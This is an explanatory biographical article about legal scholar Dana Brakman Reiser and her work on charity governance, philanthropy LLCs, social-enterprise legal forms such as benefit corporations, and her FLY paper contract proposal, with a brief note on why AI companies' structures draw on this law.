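# Dana Brakman Reiser: her career and her work on nonprofits, social enterprise and the structure of AI companies

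## Career, teaching and field of law

Dana Brakman Reiser is an American legal scholar who holds the Centennial chair at Brooklyn Law School in New York, where she has taught since 2001. She studies the law of charities and of businesses that pursue a social purpose along with profit. She has written two books with the law professor Steven A. Dean, one on such businesses (2017) and one on philanthropy that works through business entities (2023).

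People who study AI companies read her work because two of the leading developers have unusual legal structures. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit corporation and later raised money through an attached for-profit company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a for-profit company with a stated public benefit, and a separate trust holds special shares that let it elect directors. Long before either company existed, charity lawyers argued over who should choose the directors of such an organisation, whom those directors must serve, and who can sue them if they fail.

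She has written directly about one of the two, OpenAI. ProMarket's *Dana Brakman Reiser*, her author page on a website about economics and law, lists a piece in which she and another law professor assessed Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against the company. She has otherwise written little about AI. Brooklyn Law School's *Dana Brakman Reiser*, a list of her publications from her student work to 2025, has no title that mentions it. Most of her relevant work is about general law, which other people apply to AI companies.

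### Education and posts

Brakman Reiser took her BA at the University of Pennsylvania in 1995, with honours in political science and a prize for the best thesis in political theory. That year Indiana University's Center on Philanthropy issued her working paper on collective action problems in nonprofit fundraising, which arise when each possible donor waits for the others to give. She then went to Harvard Law School, where she was a notes editor of the *Harvard Law Review*, and graduated in 1998. These dates and most of those for her later posts come from Brooklyn Law School's *Dana Brakman Reiser*, a curriculum vitae from about 2023.

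After Harvard she spent a year as a law clerk to Judge Bruce Selya of the federal appeals court for the First Circuit. From August 1999 to May 2001 she was a legal fellow in the general counsel's office of Partners HealthCare, a nonprofit hospital group in Boston. While there, she sat on a Boston Bar Association task force on revising the Massachusetts statute for nonprofit corporations. Her first full-length article, published in the *Rutgers Law Review* in 2001, was on a subject close to her work at Partners, the duties of a parent corporation that is the sole member of a nonprofit in a health care system.

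Brooklyn Law School hired her as an assistant professor in 2001 and promoted her to associate professor in 2004 and full professor in 2007. She was Vice Dean from 2013 to 2015, spent 2018–19 as a visiting professor at Fordham University School of Law, and was named Centennial Professor of Law at Brooklyn in 2020. In the school's announcement, *Professor Dana Brakman Reiser Named Centennial Professor of Law* (2020), Dean Michael Cahill called her "one of the most well-regarded and influential scholars in her field". The school's faculty page, *Dana Brakman Reiser*, says her work on social enterprise has "defined the field". Both judgements come from her employer. ProMarket's page uses the same phrase, but its biography matches Brooklyn's almost word for word, so it isn't an independent assessment.

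Her public service has mostly concerned how nonprofits govern themselves. In 2004 she took part in a US Senate Finance Committee staff roundtable on proposals about tax-exempt organisations. She also sat on an expert panel that advised the Department of Commerce on ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, including how to govern it after the US government gave up its role. Her Brooklyn Law School CV lists her as a director of the employment nonprofit Generation: You Employed since 2019.

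### Courses

She teaches Corporations, Nonprofit Law, Social Enterprise, Property, and Trusts and Estates. Corporations is a standard course at American law schools. It covers how companies raise money from investors who do not run them, and most of the law taught in it regulates relations between those investors and the managers, according to Temple Law School's course description, *Corporations* (2025).

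Nonprofit Law covers what changes when an organisation has no investors. Brakman Reiser's syllabus *Law of Nonprofit Organizations* (2020) sets out 21 classes on state law, under which people form and run organisations, and federal tax law, which determines whether an organisation owes income tax and whether its donors can deduct their gifts. Three classes deal with fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors to act with care and loyalty. Care means roughly that directors inform themselves and pay attention. Loyalty means that they put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. A fourth class covers how this duty is enforced, and two more cover where a charity's assets go when it dissolves. One class is on hybrid forms. For the last class, on private foundations, she assigned her own 2018 article on wealthy donors who give through limited liability companies.

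The third course, Brooklyn Law School's *Social Enterprise Seminar*, covers topics that fall between the other two. These include corporate giving, socially responsible investing, philanthropy divisions inside companies such as Google, and the growing commercial activity of charities. For each topic, students ask where the line between for-profit and nonprofit should be and how the law should enforce it.

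### The American Law Institute and other professional roles

Brakman Reiser has been a member of the American Law Institute since 2008 and served as Associate Reporter on its project on nonprofit law. The Institute is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and law professors that has written systematic statements of American law since 1923. Its texts do not bind courts, but American courts had cited them more than 191,000 times by June 2013, according to the Institute's *Annual Report 2012 / 2013* (2013).

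A reporter, usually a law professor, does the drafting. The American Law Institute's *Project Life Cycle* describes the process. The reporters write a preliminary draft of part of the project and take it to a panel of expert advisers and a group of interested members. They revise it and send it to the Council, the Institute's governing body, which can return it for more work or pass it on to the annual meeting, where the members vote. Anything the members reject goes back to the reporters, and the cycle repeats until both the Council and the membership have approved every part.

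The nonprofit project took almost two decades to get through this process. The Council approved it in 2000 as a set of Principles, which the American Law Institute addresses mainly to legislatures, agencies and private bodies. In 2014 the Council turned it into a Restatement, which is written for courts and sets out existing law. According to The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight*, the Council made the change because the drafts had mostly been describing existing law. Members approved the last part in May 2019, and the Institute published the *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* in 2021. The 670-page volume is the Institute's first Restatement of charity law.

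Brakman Reiser's part in this was short, lasting from 2012 to 2013 according to her Brooklyn Law School CV. The American Law Institute's own lists from those years do not include her. Its *2011-2012 Annual Report* (2012) lists Evelyn Brody of Chicago-Kent College of Law as reporter and Jill Horwitz of UCLA as associate reporter. A year later, the reporters were Horwitz and Marion Fremont-Smith of Harvard, with no associate. Brakman Reiser could have been appointed after the first list and left before the second, but only her CV gives the dates. Her Brooklyn biographies and Fordham University School of Law's *Dana Brakman Reiser* also mention the role, without dates.

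If the dates are right, Brakman Reiser worked on the Principles and left before the project became a Restatement. The published volume lists neither her nor Brody, who had been drafting since at least 2007, among its reporters, so the list seems to omit people who had left by the time of the change. Some of the earlier text probably survives. A participant in the project reported on the UC Davis School of Law faculty blog (2015) that the Institute would adapt the work on the Principles for the new format. The dates in Brody's *Principles of the Law of Nonprofit Organizations, various drafts* (2013) suggest that the chapter on enforcement was in progress during Brakman Reiser's time on the project, though nothing ties her to particular passages.

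She and Brody had earlier co-edited two symposia at Chicago-Kent, one in 2004 on who monitors the people who run charities and one in 2015 on how different countries regulate nonprofits. In the Association of American Law Schools, Brakman Reiser served on the executive committee of the section on nonprofit law and philanthropy from 2008 to 2012 and chaired the section in the final year. She also served on the executive committee of the business law section from 2019 to 2021.

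### One organisation, set up three ways

In the law she studies, a nonprofit corporation can make a profit, but it has no owners with a right to take that profit out, so any surplus must go to its stated purposes. A charity is a nonprofit whose purposes the law recognises as benefiting the public, such as education or the relief of poverty, so a golf club can be a nonprofit without being a charity. Charities usually pay no income tax, and their donors can usually deduct what they give.

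A social enterprise is a business that pursues both profit for its owners and a social good. The term refers to the business's aims rather than its legal form, so an ordinary corporation can be one. "Hybrid entity," by contrast, means a legal form, or an arrangement of several entities, that combines features of a business and a charity.

Suppose two founders want to start Marlow Lab, which will test water from private wells. The lab earns good money from suburban homeowners and loses money on cheap tests in poor farming counties. At the end of its fifth year it has $2 million left over. The founders could have set it up in any of these ways:

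| | Business corporation | Charity | Hybrid: a charity that controls a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The founders and other shareholders | Nobody | The charity and outside investors own the company; nobody owns the charity |
| Who chooses the directors? | The shareholders, by vote | Usually the sitting directors; in some charities, the members | The charity's board chooses its own successors and, through its voting shares, the company's directors |
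| Whom do the directors serve? | The corporation and its shareholders | The charity's stated purposes | The charity's directors serve its purposes; the company's directors serve the company and its shareholders, unless its legal form adds a duty to consider the public |
| Who may receive the $2 million? | The shareholders, as dividends | Nobody; the money stays in water testing | The investors take their share; the charity's share stays in water testing |

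A director proposes to stop the farm tests. In the business corporation, the board may well agree, since profits would rise. It doesn't have to, because courts give directors wide discretion over business decisions and the board might think the tests help the lab's reputation. But shareholders who want bigger dividends can elect a different board.

The charity's directors start from its purpose. If Marlow's founding documents give that purpose as safe water for people who cannot afford testing, the farm tests are the reason it exists, and the suburban tests are a way to pay for them. The directors can pay staff a reasonable salary, but they would breach their duty of loyalty if they dropped the farm work and paid themselves the savings.

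If the directors do it anyway, no shareholders can vote them out, and a lawsuit needs a plaintiff with standing, the right to bring that particular claim before a court. In a business corporation, a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf when directors breach their duties. For a charity, that job falls mainly to the state attorney general. A farming family that relied on the tests or a donor who gave Marlow a million dollars usually cannot sue merely because the board has strayed. There are exceptions, including for people with what the law calls a special interest in the charity, and the Restatement has a chapter on them.

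The founders would choose the hybrid mostly because laboratory equipment is expensive and a charity cannot sell shares. One option is a single hybrid form such as the benefit corporation, a for-profit corporation whose directors must consider public benefit as well as shareholders' returns. Its shareholders still elect the board, so the farm tests depend a good deal on the shareholders' patience.

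In the two-part version, the charity holds all the votes, and the investors' shares give them only a claim on profits. The charity can therefore replace any company director who tries to end the farm tests. But the company will need more money in a year or two, and investors can refuse to provide it until the losses stop. The charity's board then has to decide whether giving in would serve the charity's purposes, by paying for more tests later, or abandon those purposes. The farming families have no vote in that decision.

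## Charity oversight and philanthropy run through businesses

Between 2003 and 2007, Brakman Reiser published five articles on how nonprofits govern themselves and who oversees them. These articles deal with how hard it is to hold a charity's directors accountable, since no shareholders can vote them out and few people can sue them. From 2009 she also wrote about donors who run their philanthropy through a business, where most charity law doesn't apply.

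### Corporate reform for nonprofit boards

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened financial reporting and auditing rules for public companies. Charities also had scandals in those years, and some politicians and nonprofit leaders wanted to copy parts of the Act. *Confidence in the Nonprofit Sector Through Sarbanes-Oxley-Style Reforms*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, covers three of their ideas, which would have officers certify the financial statements, auditors check them, and boards set up independent audit committees.

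Brakman Reiser responded in 2004 with "Enron.org", an article in the *UC Davis Law Review*. Its subtitle, which Brooklyn Law School gives as "Why Sarbanes-Oxley Will Not Ensure Comprehensive Nonprofit Accountability", states her position. The word "comprehensive" matters because an audit can show that a charity's accounts are accurate, but not whether its directors still pursue its purpose. Marlow Lab, for example, could pass every audit after dropping its farm tests and spending the money on more suburban ones.

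The *Michigan Law Review* note is more favorable, concluding that the three reforms would do nonprofits more good than harm because they would raise donors' confidence at little cost. Both views could be right, since an audit may be worth its price and still not reveal that a board has strayed.

Congress was considering much broader changes. *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Brakman Reiser and Brody's introduction to the Chicago-Kent symposium on monitoring charities, described a Senate staff draft with a huge number of possible reforms. Many would have greatly expanded federal power over charities and the people who run them.

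Corporate reformers also wanted more independent directors, roughly those without close ties to the company or its managers. In *Director Independence in the Independent Sector* (2007), Brakman Reiser identified three worries behind this reform: directors may have money at stake in the board's decisions, they may lack objectivity, and one person may dominate them. She argued that each worry takes a different form in a nonprofit, and used those differences to examine whether and how requiring more independent directors would help there. At Marlow Lab, for instance, no director owns shares that would rise in value if the farm tests stopped. But a founder who had recruited the whole board could dominate it, even if no director had a financial tie to her.

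She later applied the same concern to international regulation. International regulators sometimes invite non-governmental organisations to take part in their work to make up for a lack of democratic control. In *Linking NGO Accountability and the Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2011), Brakman Reiser and Kelly argued that these organisations can do this only if their own governance is accountable.

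### Google.org

When Google went public in 2004, it pledged 1 percent of its stock, worth about $1 billion, and 1 percent of its annual profits to philanthropy over 20 years. By September 2006 it had put $90 million into a traditional foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Blending Business and Charity* (2006), but it planned to run most of the effort, Google.org, as a for-profit operation.

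Brakman Reiser's essay *For-Profit Philanthropy* (2009) examines Google's decision to set up a division of its own business to work on climate change, poverty and emerging diseases. She thought this differed from ordinary corporate giving in structure and scale, and attributed the decision to a mismatch between Google's idea of philanthropy and the one built into nonprofit law.

Her later article *Disruptive Philanthropy* (2018) illustrates the mismatch with Google's engineering plans. Google wanted to use its own software to track a fleet of rechargeable cars and to give early warnings of disease. Leasing those tools to its foundation, even for one dollar, would have triggered penalty taxes on self-dealing. Google could have supplied everything free, but the foundation might then have lost its tax exemption because of its close ties to the company's business. The in-house division avoided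 the problem. It could also fund start-ups and lobby Congress, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Google's For-Profit Philanthropy*.

In return, Google gave up tax exemption. It would owe tax if it funded the work by selling shares at a profit or from corporate earnings, though a corporation could deduct charitable gifts up to a ceiling of 10 percent. Google had no foundation return to publish and kept full control, so its managers could redirect the work whenever they liked, and they changed its approach over time. By 2018, Google.org described its mission as helping innovative nonprofits by connecting them to "the best of Google".

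### The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative

In December 2015 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, the paediatrician Priscilla Chan, announced that they would give away 99 percent of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the shares were then worth $45 billion. To give the money away, they formed the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) as a limited liability company (LLC), a type of business that shields its owners from the company's debts and lets them set almost any rules for running it. Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Apple's founder, had already set up the Emerson Collective as an LLC in 2004.

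Brakman Reiser calls these vehicles philanthropy LLCs and compares them with private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one donor or family that mostly make grants to other organisations. Her figures reflect the law in 2018.

The LLC's biggest apparent disadvantage is that a donor gets no deduction for moving assets into it, but she can still get one when the LLC gives those assets to a public charity. For example, a donor with an income of $50 million might want to give away shares worth $12 million that cost her almost nothing. If she gives them to a foundation, she can deduct up to 20 percent of her income, or $10 million that year. If she moves them to her own LLC, she gets no deduction, but she owes no tax either, because she still owns the shares through the LLC. If the LLC then gives them to a public charity, such as a university, she can deduct up to 30 percent of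 her income, which covers the full $12 million, and the university can sell the shares tax-free. She owes tax on the gain only if the LLC sells the shares itself, for example to invest in a start-up.

The estate tax is harder to avoid. Whatever the donor still holds in the LLC when she dies is part of her estate, which is taxed at a top rate of 40 percent. She can leave it to her husband untaxed, and he can leave it to a charity, but the family can't keep a fortune in the LLC tax-free for generations as it could in a foundation.

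On the other rules the LLC has a clear advantage for the donor:

| | Private foundation | CZI, as an LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Required payout | 5 percent of assets a year, with penalty taxes on any shortfall | None |
| Political activity | 20 percent tax on spending on lobbying or campaigns, rising to 100 percent if the foundation doesn't get the money back; possible loss of exemption | No limits beyond general disclosure and campaign-finance law |
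| Self-dealing | Penalty taxes on sales or leases between the foundation and its donors or managers, even at a fair price; pay must be reasonable | Hardly any limits; a Delaware LLC can even waive fiduciary duties |
| Stake in one company | Usually 20 percent of the voting stock, less whatever the donors and managers hold; 200 percent tax on any excess still there after five years | No limit |
| Public reporting | A yearly public return with donors' names and top salaries | None; the owners report income on confidential tax returns |
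| Taking the money back | Forbidden | Allowed |

If the couple had put all $45 billion into a foundation at once, the payout rule would have required about $2.25 billion a year. CZI's largest charitable commitment in its early years was $3 billion over ten years, for medical research. The comparison is rough because they planned to hand over the shares gradually.

CZI soon used its freedom in politics and investment. It hired David Plouffe, a former adviser to President Obama, to run its policy work, and put George W. Bush's 2004 campaign manager in charge of its policy advisory board. It also invested $24 million in Andela, a company that trains engineers in Africa.

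The limit on company stakes may have mattered most to Zuckerberg, because he intended to keep control of Facebook and a foundation would have had to sell most of his shares within a few years. At first he didn't want to give voting shares even to CZI. In 2016 Facebook's board approved a plan to issue non-voting shares that he could donate while he kept his votes. Shareholders sued, and he dropped the plan just before trial in September 2017. The plan would not have worked for a foundation either, because a foundation can hold non-voting shares freely only if its leaders and main donors own no more than 20 percent of the company's votes, and Zuckerberg meant to keep far more.

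The couple also have a private foundation, though it doesn't coordinate their giving. Its return for 2016 shows that it received over $1 billion in Facebook stock from CZI and granted about $21 million to two public charities. Anyone can look up those figures because a foundation, unlike CZI, has to file a public return.

In 2018 Brakman Reiser was undecided about whether philanthropy through LLCs was bad for society. She worried that it would give more influence to people who already had a lot. But she noted that charity regulators are chronically short of money, which weakens the rules that LLCs escape, and she thought the possible social return "could be worth the risks". She also saw no easy targeted fix, because too many ordinary businesses are LLCs and Congress has little basis for imposing conditions on donors who ask for no tax benefit. Amarante (2018) was more critical, arguing that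 the move to LLCs strengthens each of the traditional objections to philanthropy.

### The 2023 book

Brakman Reiser and Dean take a darker view in their book *For-Profit Philanthropy*, whose subtitle refers to "elite power" and a "threat". Brakman Reiser had already defined for-profit philanthropy in a 2019 talk with the same title, as the movement of practices, players and norms from the for-profit sector into philanthropy. The book examines this movement in philanthropy LLCs, donor-advised funds and strategic corporate giving.

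Brakman Reiser and Dean base their argument on what *The Rise of Philanthropy LLCs and the Erosion of the Bargain* (2023) calls the bargain of 1969, the year Congress passed the main restrictions on private foundations. *For-Profit Philanthropy Is Eroding the Legal Foundations of Charitable Giving*, their summary of the book in Inside Philanthropy, explains that legislators knew it would be hard to get much more tax out of the richest Americans, so they settled for some control over their giving. Donors kept their tax advantages and chose their own causes. In exchange, they had to disclose what they did and spend on a timetable, which gave the public some reason to trust them. Donors can now get more privacy and freedom elsewhere at little tax cost, which leaves the public without either the revenue or the control.

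Nobody knows how many philanthropy LLCs there are, because founders don't have to announce them. In 2018 Brakman Reiser predicted that they would spread from technology billionaires to ordinary millionaires. The consultancy Bridgespan (2024) reports that the most generous donors increasingly use LLCs and donor-advised funds. This supports her prediction for the very rich but is little evidence about ordinary millionaires.

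A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, often one tied to an investment firm such as Fidelity or Goldman Sachs. The donor takes the whole tax deduction when she pays in and can't take the money back. She then recommends grants, and the sponsor nearly always follows her advice. There is no deadline for making grants, so the money can stay in the account indefinitely, and her children can inherit the right to advise. The sponsor earns a fee on what it holds, which Brakman Reiser and Dean see as a reason for it to hoard the money. They cite a $1.9 billion contribution by Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, to a fund at Goldman Sachs, which became public only because the tax authority accidentally leaked it.

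In strategic corporate giving, a company uses philanthropy to open new markets, develop products or keep its staff. General Motors, Google and Pearson went furthest by bringing their giving in-house. A company loses little tax benefit by doing so, because it can deduct charitable gifts with or without a foundation and can deduct public relations spending even more easily.

The authors don't expect donors to go back to foundations, so most of their proposals try to rebuild trust in the new vehicles. They support the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, a bill meant to push money out of dormant donor-advised funds. For LLCs, they suggest that founders promise to be open about their giving and hand a watchdog group an irrevocable election to have the LLC taxed as a corporation. If the founders broke the promise, the watchdog could presumably file the election. The LLC's income would then be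 taxed twice, once in the company and again when it reached the owners, and the owners could no longer deduct the LLC's gifts on their own returns.

Their larger proposals would change election and campaign-spending law and give workers a role in governing any corporation that wants to spend money on politics. They call these proposals a "More Perfect Bargain", according to *The Future of Elite Giving*, a review of the book in Stanford Social Innovation Review.

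The reviewer likes the proposals but doubts the history behind them. Brakman Reiser and Dean concede that no one formally negotiated the 1969 law, and the reviewer cites research showing that donors created far fewer foundations and closed more of them after it passed, which suggests they had not agreed to it. The reviewer also finds little evidence that the law made the public trust rich donors, or that trust has fallen since. This is a serious problem for the book, and Brakman Reiser and Dean make it worse by writing in their own summary that public suspicion of elite philanthropy is still low by historical standards, even as donors abandon the foundation. If the foundation rules had kept suspicion down, it should have started to rise by now. Trust may still fall as more people learn how the new vehicles work.

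Other commentators think the new vehicles do more good than harm. The Milken Institute's *Find Philanthropic Flexibility with an LLC* recommends them because a donor can combine grants, lobbying and investment to address a problem. In Alliance magazine's *Philanthropic LLCs often get a bad press*, a specialist in raising money for social causes complains that critics consider only the supply side. If donors give more because they can give flexibly, people who need the money may reasonably care little which legal form it came through.

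Brakman Reiser had made much the same case in 2018, adding that society gains from the use of a donor's money even if the donor later takes it back. But she said the benefit depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. An LLC is a gain if its money would otherwise have bought a yacht, but may not be if the money would have gone to ordinary charities. An early study found that impact investing, which seeks a social return along with a financial one, had displaced only a little charitable giving, but it didn't look at LLCs. She called the question of how much new money LLCs bring "essentially irresolvable".

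In 2023 she and Dean again accepted that the new vehicles might unlock new resources, and asked for safeguards that would let the public trust them. Disclosure would also help settle whether LLCs increase giving. An LLC's founders don't have to tell anyone how much they put in, how much reached charities or how much they took back, so there is no good way to show that giving has increased.

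## Legal forms for companies with a social mission

Unlike donors who spend their own money through a philanthropy LLC, founders of social enterprises usually need other people's money. Brakman Reiser's work on these businesses starts from how hard it is for founders and investors to trust each other.

Suppose the founder of Marlow Lab sets it up as a company and looks for investors who like the idea of cheap tests in farming counties. They accept a lower return for this, but worry that once the lab is valuable she will drop the tests and keep the extra profit. She worries that they will vote in a board that drops the tests, or sell their shares to someone who would. None of this matters while the farm tests pay for themselves. But Brakman Reiser (2011) pointed out that profit and social good are bound to conflict at times. If doing good always raised profits, ordinary companies would already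 do as much of it as anyone could want.

She and Dean compare the problem to the stag hunt, the game theory puzzle behind the title of their 2013 article *Hunting Stag with FLY Paper*. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Both would prefer to share the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases a hare gets nothing. So the hunt can fail even though both want the stag, because neither is sure the other will cooperate. Brakman Reiser and Dean think the law can provide that assurance.

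The ordinary legal forms offer little help to a company with a social mission, since a charity can't sell shares and a business corporation's new shareholders get votes. Many directors also believe the law obliges them to maximise profit. In *A Tall Order*, a 2025 review essay, Brakman Reiser plays down the legal risk, because courts give directors so much discretion that shareholders would rarely sue over a social project, let alone win. She thinks the stronger pressure to maximise profit comes from business culture, pay tied to the share price and the rise of private equity. A small company can ignore most of this pressure, but one that wants to grow very large will find that hard.

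### The low-profit limited liability company

In 2008 Vermont created the first American legal form for social enterprises, the low-profit limited liability company (L3C). An L3C must significantly further a charitable or educational purpose, and earning income can't be one of its significant purposes. If it does make a profit, it can distribute all of it to its investors, either while it operates or when it closes.

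The L3C statutes don't address managers' fiduciary duties. The lawyer John Tyler argued that their wording implies a duty to put the charitable purpose ahead of profit, but the owners can usually reduce such duties in the company's operating agreement, and only the owners can enforce them. No public official oversees an L3C's mission, and the company doesn't have to report on its charitable work.

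An L3C that stops pursuing its purpose automatically becomes an ordinary LLC and keeps its assets, staff and limited liability. If Marlow were an L3C, its founder could end the farm tests without the investors' approval, and they might not find out. If the owners sell the company, the form doesn't reserve any of the price for the mission. In *Creative Financing for Social Enterprise* (2014), Brakman Reiser and Dean called the signal an L3C gives investors "far from reassuring".

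Nine states had L3Cs in 2011. According to *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law*, the 2025–26 annual report of New York University's Grunin Center, eight states have them now, and Rhode Island legislators tried to abolish the form in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

### The benefit corporation

Maryland passed the first benefit corporation statute in 2010. The form's main promoter was B Lab, a nonprofit that also runs a private certification scheme for "B Corps". The names are easy to confuse, but B Lab can certify a company of any legal form, and a benefit corporation doesn't need to be certified.

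A benefit corporation must aim for a material positive impact on society and the environment. It chooses a standard set by an independent body and assesses its own impact against it. Its directors must consider how their decisions affect workers, customers, the community and the environment as well as shareholders. They don't have to give any of these groups priority, and they owe no legal duty to the people the company sets out to help. Marlow's board could therefore consider the farming families' interests and still end their tests.

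Only shareholders can sue over the mission, unless the company's charter extends the right to others. Unlike with a charity, no attorney general or regulator is responsible for protecting the mission. The company must publish regular reports on its public benefit, but only Minnesota penalises companies that don't, and early studies found very poor compliance elsewhere.

The early statutes required the approval of holders of two-thirds of the shares for a company to become a benefit corporation or stop being one. A company that gives up the status keeps all its assets. Directors can reject a takeover bid to protect the mission, and some statutes expressly let them consider the value of staying independent. But shareholders who want the money can elect different directors or sell their shares to the bidder.

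In 2013, Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, added its own version, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, but the statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get. An informed director with no conflict of interest meets the requirement as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision, so a court will rarely overturn an honest choice, whether it favors profit or the social mission.

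Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law limits who can sue over how directors balance competing interests. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the smaller of 2 percent and $2 million worth. In a listed company worth $10 billion, a group with $2 million in shares could sue. In a private company worth the same amount, the group would need $200 million. Employees, customers and farming families can't sue unless they own enough shares. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, and it doesn't have to use an outside standard.

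Delaware originally required a two-thirds shareholder vote to give up PBC status. In 2014 Brakman Reiser and Dean accepted that this protected founders more than an ordinary corporation did, but thought determined investors could still get their way. Delaware dropped the requirement in 2020. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can now end a company's PBC status if the board proposes it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

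### Her criticism of the forms

Brakman Reiser wrote about these problems before most of the statutes existed. In *Governing and Financing Blended Enterprise*, a 2010 article in the *Chicago-Kent Law Review*, she used the term "blended enterprise" for these businesses. In a companion essay in the *Vermont Law Review*, she called their central difficulty the "dual mission dilemma", because such a business must consistently pursue both profit and a social mission.

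Brakman Reiser's 2011 article in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, "Benefit Corporations: A Sustainable Form of Organization?", mostly concludes that they are not. She wanted a hybrid form to set out when profit comes first and when the social good does, and to give someone the means to enforce those priorities. She considered it progress that the benefit corporation lets founders state both goals. But directors' duty to consider everyone's interests gives shareholders no standard for deciding that a director has failed.

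Shareholders also have little reason to object. If Marlow drops the farm tests, its profits rise, and only the shareholders, who receive those profits, have standing to challenge the decision. Brakman Reiser credited the form with requiring public reports that said more about a company's social goals than an ordinary company or an L3C had to publish. But she expected weak enforcement to limit the form's appeal to investors and keep it from becoming a strong brand.

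*Theorizing Forms for Social Enterprise*, published in the *Emory Law Journal* in 2013, deals with hybrid forms more generally. In another 2013 essay, Brakman Reiser considered how state attorneys general might regulate the new forms, an option other scholars had mostly ignored.

By 2014 she and Dean had concluded that trying to solve the problem through new legal forms was largely "a wasted effort". They noted that founders had set up only 55 PBCs in Delaware in the first 90 days, in a state where people formed more than 145,000 legal entities in 2012. Ninety days was too short to judge a new form, but their main objection was that neither founders nor investors could rely on it. They thought a well-drafted investment contract would work better.

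### The 2017 book

*Social Enterprise Law*, which Brakman Reiser wrote with Dean, includes such a contract but also proposes a new legal form and a tax regime. One review, *Law's Facilitating Role in the Field of Social Enterprise*, calls the book "pathbreaking". Brakman Reiser and Dean count a company as a social enterprise only if it will, at least sometimes, give up profit for social good. They show why the definition needs this test with the example of Goldman Sachs, which also advertises a commitment to tackling social problems.

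The legal form is the mission-protected hybrid (MPH), which Brakman Reiser and Dean (2018) describe in a summary of the book for their law school's magazine. An MPH must put its social mission first. Its directors can still choose profit in a particular case, but only as a deliberate exception. The form also limits payouts, as charity law does. A company that converts into an ordinary business must give part of its assets to an organisation that still serves the cause. If that part were 30 percent, a Marlow Lab worth $10 million would have to give $3 million to another group that tests wells for poor families. Brakman Reiser and Dean concede that enforcing these rules would take a lot of resources.

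Brakman Reiser and Dean call their tax regime SE(c)(3), after section 501(c)(3), the part of the tax code that covers charities. A company that opted in would get a tax benefit for spending on its mission, but its owners would pay more tax on dividends and capital gains. Founders who meant to spend heavily on the mission could pay less tax overall, while those who planned to take profits out would pay more. The regime is meant for small companies that raise money through crowdfunding and can't afford elaborate contracts. But someone would have to decide which spending counts. If Marlow bought a machine for both suburban and farm tests, for example, they would have to decide how much of its cost was for the mission. Brakman Reiser and Dean acknowledge that measuring commitment to a mission is daunting, and all their proposals would work better with a reliable measure.

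Their contract, which they call FLY (flexible low-yield) paper, needs no legislation. It is a long-term loan at a below-market interest rate, and the lenders can convert it into most of the company's shares if the founder sells out.

Suppose investors lend Marlow $1 million for ten years at 2 percent, when an ordinary lender would charge 8 percent. They give up $60,000 a year in interest, which suggests that they care about the farm tests. The founder owns all 1 million shares. If she agrees to sell the company, the lenders can swap their loan for 4 million new shares, or 80 percent of the total. Marlow is now worth $4 million, and a buyer who would cancel the farm tests offers $10 million for it.

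| | Lenders have | Founder has |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | A $1 million loan | A stake worth $3 million |
| Sale with an ordinary loan | $1 million | $9 million |
| Sale with FLY paper | $8 million | $2 million |

With an ordinary loan, the founder would triple her money by selling, but with FLY paper she would lose $1 million, so she has a reason to keep the lab and its farm tests. The lenders can still allow a good sale. If another buyer offered $6 million and promised to keep the tests, the lenders could take repayment instead of converting their loan, and the founder would get $5 million.

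But a sellout would also pay the lenders very well. When the first buyer appears, they could offer to take only half the shares. They and the founder would then each get $5 million, more than either has without a sale. FLY paper can stop one side from selling out alone, but it can't stop the two from agreeing to sell. Brakman Reiser and Dean count on the low interest rate to attract lenders who would refuse such a deal. In this example, though, $60,000 a year is little to give up for a chance at several million dollars.

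The authors acknowledge other limits. FLY paper does nothing about gradual mission drift, such as a few fewer farm tests each year, unless the contract makes that a trigger for conversion. A contract can list obvious abuses, such as excessive pay for the founder, but it can't cover everything. An optional feature lets a young company pay interest in more FLY paper instead of cash, but if the company then goes bankrupt, the lenders may get nothing.

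In 2014, some investors, including a fund run by RSF Social Finance, were already using ordinary convertible loans to protect a company's mission. Investors haven't adopted FLY paper in the same way. The trade magazine Impact Entrepreneur uses it as an example of the gap between designing a financial tool and getting the market to adopt it.

### Are benefit corporations worth having?

Verbos and Black (2017), in *Benefit Corporations as a Distraction*, argue that the benefit corporation is legally unnecessary. Brakman Reiser's view of directors' discretion partly supports them. She thinks an ordinary corporation could write a social commitment into its charter and would probably meet little legal opposition. But no court has yet decided whether anyone could enforce such a commitment, and she isn't convinced that the specialised forms are any safer.

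Defenders of the benefit corporation see it as more than legal permission. Clark and Babson (2012) present it as redefining what business corporations are for. ACC Docket's *Benefit Corporations*, an article for company lawyers, recommends the form as a way to earn the trust of customers and employees, who want a company to have sincere values, and of capital markets, which push it towards profit.

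How well a legal label signals a company's commitment to its social mission depends on how much an insincere company would lose by using it. A Delaware company can become a public benefit corporation by amending its charter and can usually drop the status by majority vote, so outsiders can learn little from the status alone. Flexible low-yield (FLY) paper is a better signal of the founder's intentions, because a founder who plans to sell out would lose money by issuing it.

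Michael Dorff, whose 2024 book on benefit corporations Brakman Reiser reviewed in *A Tall Order*, agrees that the forms are hard to enforce. He values them as "reinforcement tools" for people who already want to keep to a mission, and suggests ways for a board to balance mission and profit. Marlow's board could set minimum targets for both farm tests and profit, fix the amount of profit it would give up for each extra test, or maximise profit while keeping the number of tests at or above a set minimum.

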